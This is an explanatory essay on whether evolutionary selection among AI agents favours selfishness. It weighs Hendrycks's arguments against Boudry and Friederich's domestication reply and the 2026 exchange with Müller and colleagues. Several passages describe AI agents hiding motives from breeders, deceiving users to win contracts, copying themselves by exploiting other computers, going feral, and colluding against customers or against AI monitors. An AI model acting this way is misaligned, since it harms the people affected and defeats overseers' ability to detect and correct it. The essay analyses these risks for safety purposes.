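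Hendrycks expected the usual sources of cooperation to work among AIs but leave humans out. Reciprocity would include humans only if they had something to offer, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Kinship would lead AIs to favour other AIs, since humans are far more closely related to cows than to any machine. Groups of only AIs would outcompete mixed groups unless the humans contributed something useful. He also doubted that intelligence would make AIs moral. It would protect people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AIs acted on them.

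### What can humans offer, observe or withhold?

The conditions for cooperation among agents make these claims easier to test. In reciprocity, suppose an AI gives up c to help a person, and the person's help is worth b to the AI. If the person reciprocates, the AI does better by cooperating when w > c/b, where w is the probability that the two interact again. The condition does not include how much the person gains. With c = 1, w must exceed 1/b.

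| Value of human help to the AI | Chance of another round must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 1.1 | 91% |
| 0.9 | No chance is enough |

The last row describes the future Hendrycks fears, in which AIs can do everything better than people. But besides labour, humans supply electricity, chips and legal permission, and they decide which systems to copy. As long as they do, b includes the AI's own survival, so the AI has a reason to cooperate even if it has no use for human advice. The failure of reciprocity is therefore a stronger argument about what happens after humans lose control than about how they lose it. Hendrycks attributes the loss itself to competition, which he expects to make firms hand over one decision after another to AIs.

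Reputation depends on what humans can observe. If they have probability q of learning how an agent behaved, good behaviour is in the agent's interest when qb > c, where b is now what a good reputation is worth to the agent. If people notice only one breach in five, b must be more than five times c. The incentive is weaker if the agent can tell which acts people will see, because it can then behave well in those cases and cheat in the rest. AI agents might be able to read each other's complete records while people see only summaries, in which case reputation would protect AIs from one another much better than it would protect people from AIs.

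Kin selection would not favor AIs that help humans, though the comparison with cows is misleading because Hamilton's rule does not depend on overall resemblance. Helping spreads through kinship when the benefits reach others that carry the same helpful trait, and a person carries no copy of an AI's strategy. Relatedness (r) between an AI and a person is therefore zero, whereas between two copies of the same agent it can be close to 1.

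A designer can make up for the missing kinship through the scoring rule. If an agent's score includes a share s of the benefit it gives to a person, helping people spreads when

sb > c

With b = 3 and c = 1, s must exceed one third. This condition, sb > c, has the form of Hamilton's rule, except that the designer chooses s. It holds only while the designer scores the agents, and only for benefits the designer can measure, so an agent that merely appears useful scores as well as one that is.

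A commenter in the online discussion *AI and Evolution* objects that arguments like Hendrycks's may underrate group selection, since groups of altruistic AIs can outcompete groups of selfish ones. Multilevel selection theory supports this, but such altruism benefits other members of the group. People gain from it only if they belong to the group and their losses lower the group's score.

Humans can also switch an agent off or refuse to copy it, but this becomes harder as people come to depend on the agent. Hendrycks expects some AIs to become embedded in power grids and financial systems, where shutting them down would hurt everybody. A firm that switches off a profitable but harmful agent also bears the whole loss, while its competitors share the benefit. Humans who discipline AIs therefore face their own second-order free-rider problem.

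### Breeding and natural selection

The main reply to Hendrycks is based on control over copying. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Hendrycks considered the difference between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution occurs either way, but argue that the difference greatly affects which traits evolve. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, whereas breeders can select for docility.

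Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI systems so far are fully domesticated. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through copying with small changes and competition in the wild. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

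Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, dislikes all biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineers are responsible for their products in a way that nobody is for true evolution. The comparison with breeding at least accounts for that responsibility, since a breeder chooses which animals reproduce.

But breeders can choose badly. When poultry breeders selected hens individually, survival in shared cages got worse. An intelligent AI might also work out what its breeders want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent with a reason to hide selfish motives must already be selfish, so the argument may be circular. For natural selection to have caused that selfishness, each generation would also have to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

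The calculator reveals a gap in this answer. It cooperates when cooperating benefits it, and the breeders reward cooperation, so it can pass selection without deceiving anyone. Its behaviour gives the breeders no reason to reject it, and they can see its motives only when the rewards change.

Competition between companies might also undermine careful breeding. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets, with the help of regulation. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But airline passengers have a strong interest in safety because they are on board. Someone who uses an AI agent to bargain or advertise may profit when it harms strangers, and consumer choice then selects for harmful agents. Regulators could correct this, though Boudry and Friederich concede that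 AI is harder to regulate than reactors because it has many more uses and ways to fail, and engineers understand its inner workings less well.

### The exchange of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. Boudry responded in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in a shorter journal commentary, where he said they overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. He still considers such a regime dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he describes selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. He finds this worry better founded than the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will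 seek power as a means to its goals.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argued that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour (its phenotype), so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replied that breeders selected dogs this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, though he accepted that the method carries some risk.

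The risk is greater for AI because every copy of a system has the same flaw from the day of its release, whereas a breeder who misjudges a dog begins with one dangerous animal. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one situation out of 10,000. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the flaw will not show up in 1,000 random tests. If people then use the agent a million times, they can expect about 100 disasters.

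Müller and colleagues also worry that a domesticated population might go feral. An AI that deceives people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire the ability to copy itself. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They claim only that this behaviour makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible, not that evolution caused it.

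Boudry objects to applying the word "deception" to language models because, in biology, a deceiver gains something by deceiving. Moths whose wing markings fool predators leave more offspring, but a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This argument is less reassuring where people select whole agents by results. If users copy the assistants that win them the most contracts, and deception wins contracts, deceptive assistants will be copied more often.

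Boudry nevertheless endorses a proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He rejects their broader appeal to the precautionary principle, under which they would plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. He argues that planning this way can mean overlooking the benefits people lose when they give up a technology.

A ban must also define what it prohibits. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until they can measure when an AI system has become able to evolve. They suggest adding this assessment to existing risk management and applying it to the system of agents around a model as well as the model itself.

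### Cooperation at other people's expense

Even if humans keep control of copying, they may select agents that cooperate against outsiders. Suppose two AI agents sell the same product. Keeping its price high costs an agent 1 in lost sales, earns its rival 3 and makes customers pay 4 more. For the agents, this is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If both keep their prices high, each gains 2 per round and their customers lose 8.

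This is collusion, meaning cooperation among some agents that harms others. Every mechanism that supports cooperation can also support collusion, because none of the conditions rb > c, w > c/b and qb > c includes the customers' loss. The sellers can use tit-for-tat, reputation or punishment to keep each other colluding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats collusion as one of the three main ways systems of many agents can fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict. It lists selection pressures among the factors that raise these risks, since competition can favour undesirable dispositions and capabilities.

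A designer can penalize the agents for the harm by deducting from each seller's score a share s of what its high price takes from customers. This raises the cost of cooperating from 1 to 1 + 4s. With w = 0.9, tit-for-tat sellers can still resist a rival that undercuts them as long as 1 + 4s is less than 2.7. To break up the collusion, the designer must be able to detect the harm and deduct more than 42.5 per cent of it.

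Agents that have never undergone population-level selection can also coordinate against outsiders, as they did in the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in an August report.

Collusion is especially dangerous when some AIs are supposed to monitor others. Boudry expects that people will need docile, fully domesticated AIs to hunt down feral ones, and Hendrycks and Woodside want AI watchdogs. AIs selected to cooperate with each other could make poor guards. If the guards come from the same lineage as the agents they monitor, they might even recognise them, like the strategies that used handshakes to identify their own copies. A designer should therefore test whether guards report agents that treat them well, and reward the guards that do.

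### Bringing humans into the training

One answer to these problems is to include people in the training population. Ngo favoured some direct human involvement but expected it to be too expensive for more than a small minority of training, which weakens its effect. Suppose an agent that treats humans well scores 10 points more in each game with a person, but only 1 per cent of games include one. Its average lead is then 0.1 points per game. Under the copying formula in Nowak's 2026 simulations, with the strength of selection at 1, an agent comparing itself with this one will copy it 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance. If the designer counts each human game 20 times, the figure rises to about 84 per cent, but the result then depends on a few games, so luck matters more.

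Simulated people are cheaper, but agents may learn the habits of the simulation and treat real people differently.

Another answer is to vary the partners. Ngo suggested that humans would probably feel more broadly altruistic today if they had often cooperated with many different species as they evolved. He also wanted his test in unfamiliar worlds to include agents trained in very different ways. But if an agent can tell humans from AIs, it can learn a separate rule for each, and adding more kinds of AI partner will not shape its rule for humans. The human partners must vary too. Some should be unable to return a favour, and others should try to exploit the agent, so that it has to learn to distinguish people who are unable to help from those who are unwilling.

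Hendrycks proposed further safeguards, including better training objectives, an internal check that works like a conscience, and institutions in which cooperative AIs work together against those that defect. He thought each had flaws and that developers should combine them.

Müller and colleagues put control of reproduction first. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want that control to be centralised, absolute and complete. This is feasible in a closed training run, where one designer decides which agents to copy, but much harder after release, when many companies and users decide separately. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up central control, because anyone can then copy and alter the model.

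Control over copying also gives a calculating agent a reason to treat people well, but only while they hold that control. It does not change the agent's motives, so good behaviour under it is weak evidence that handing control over would be safe.
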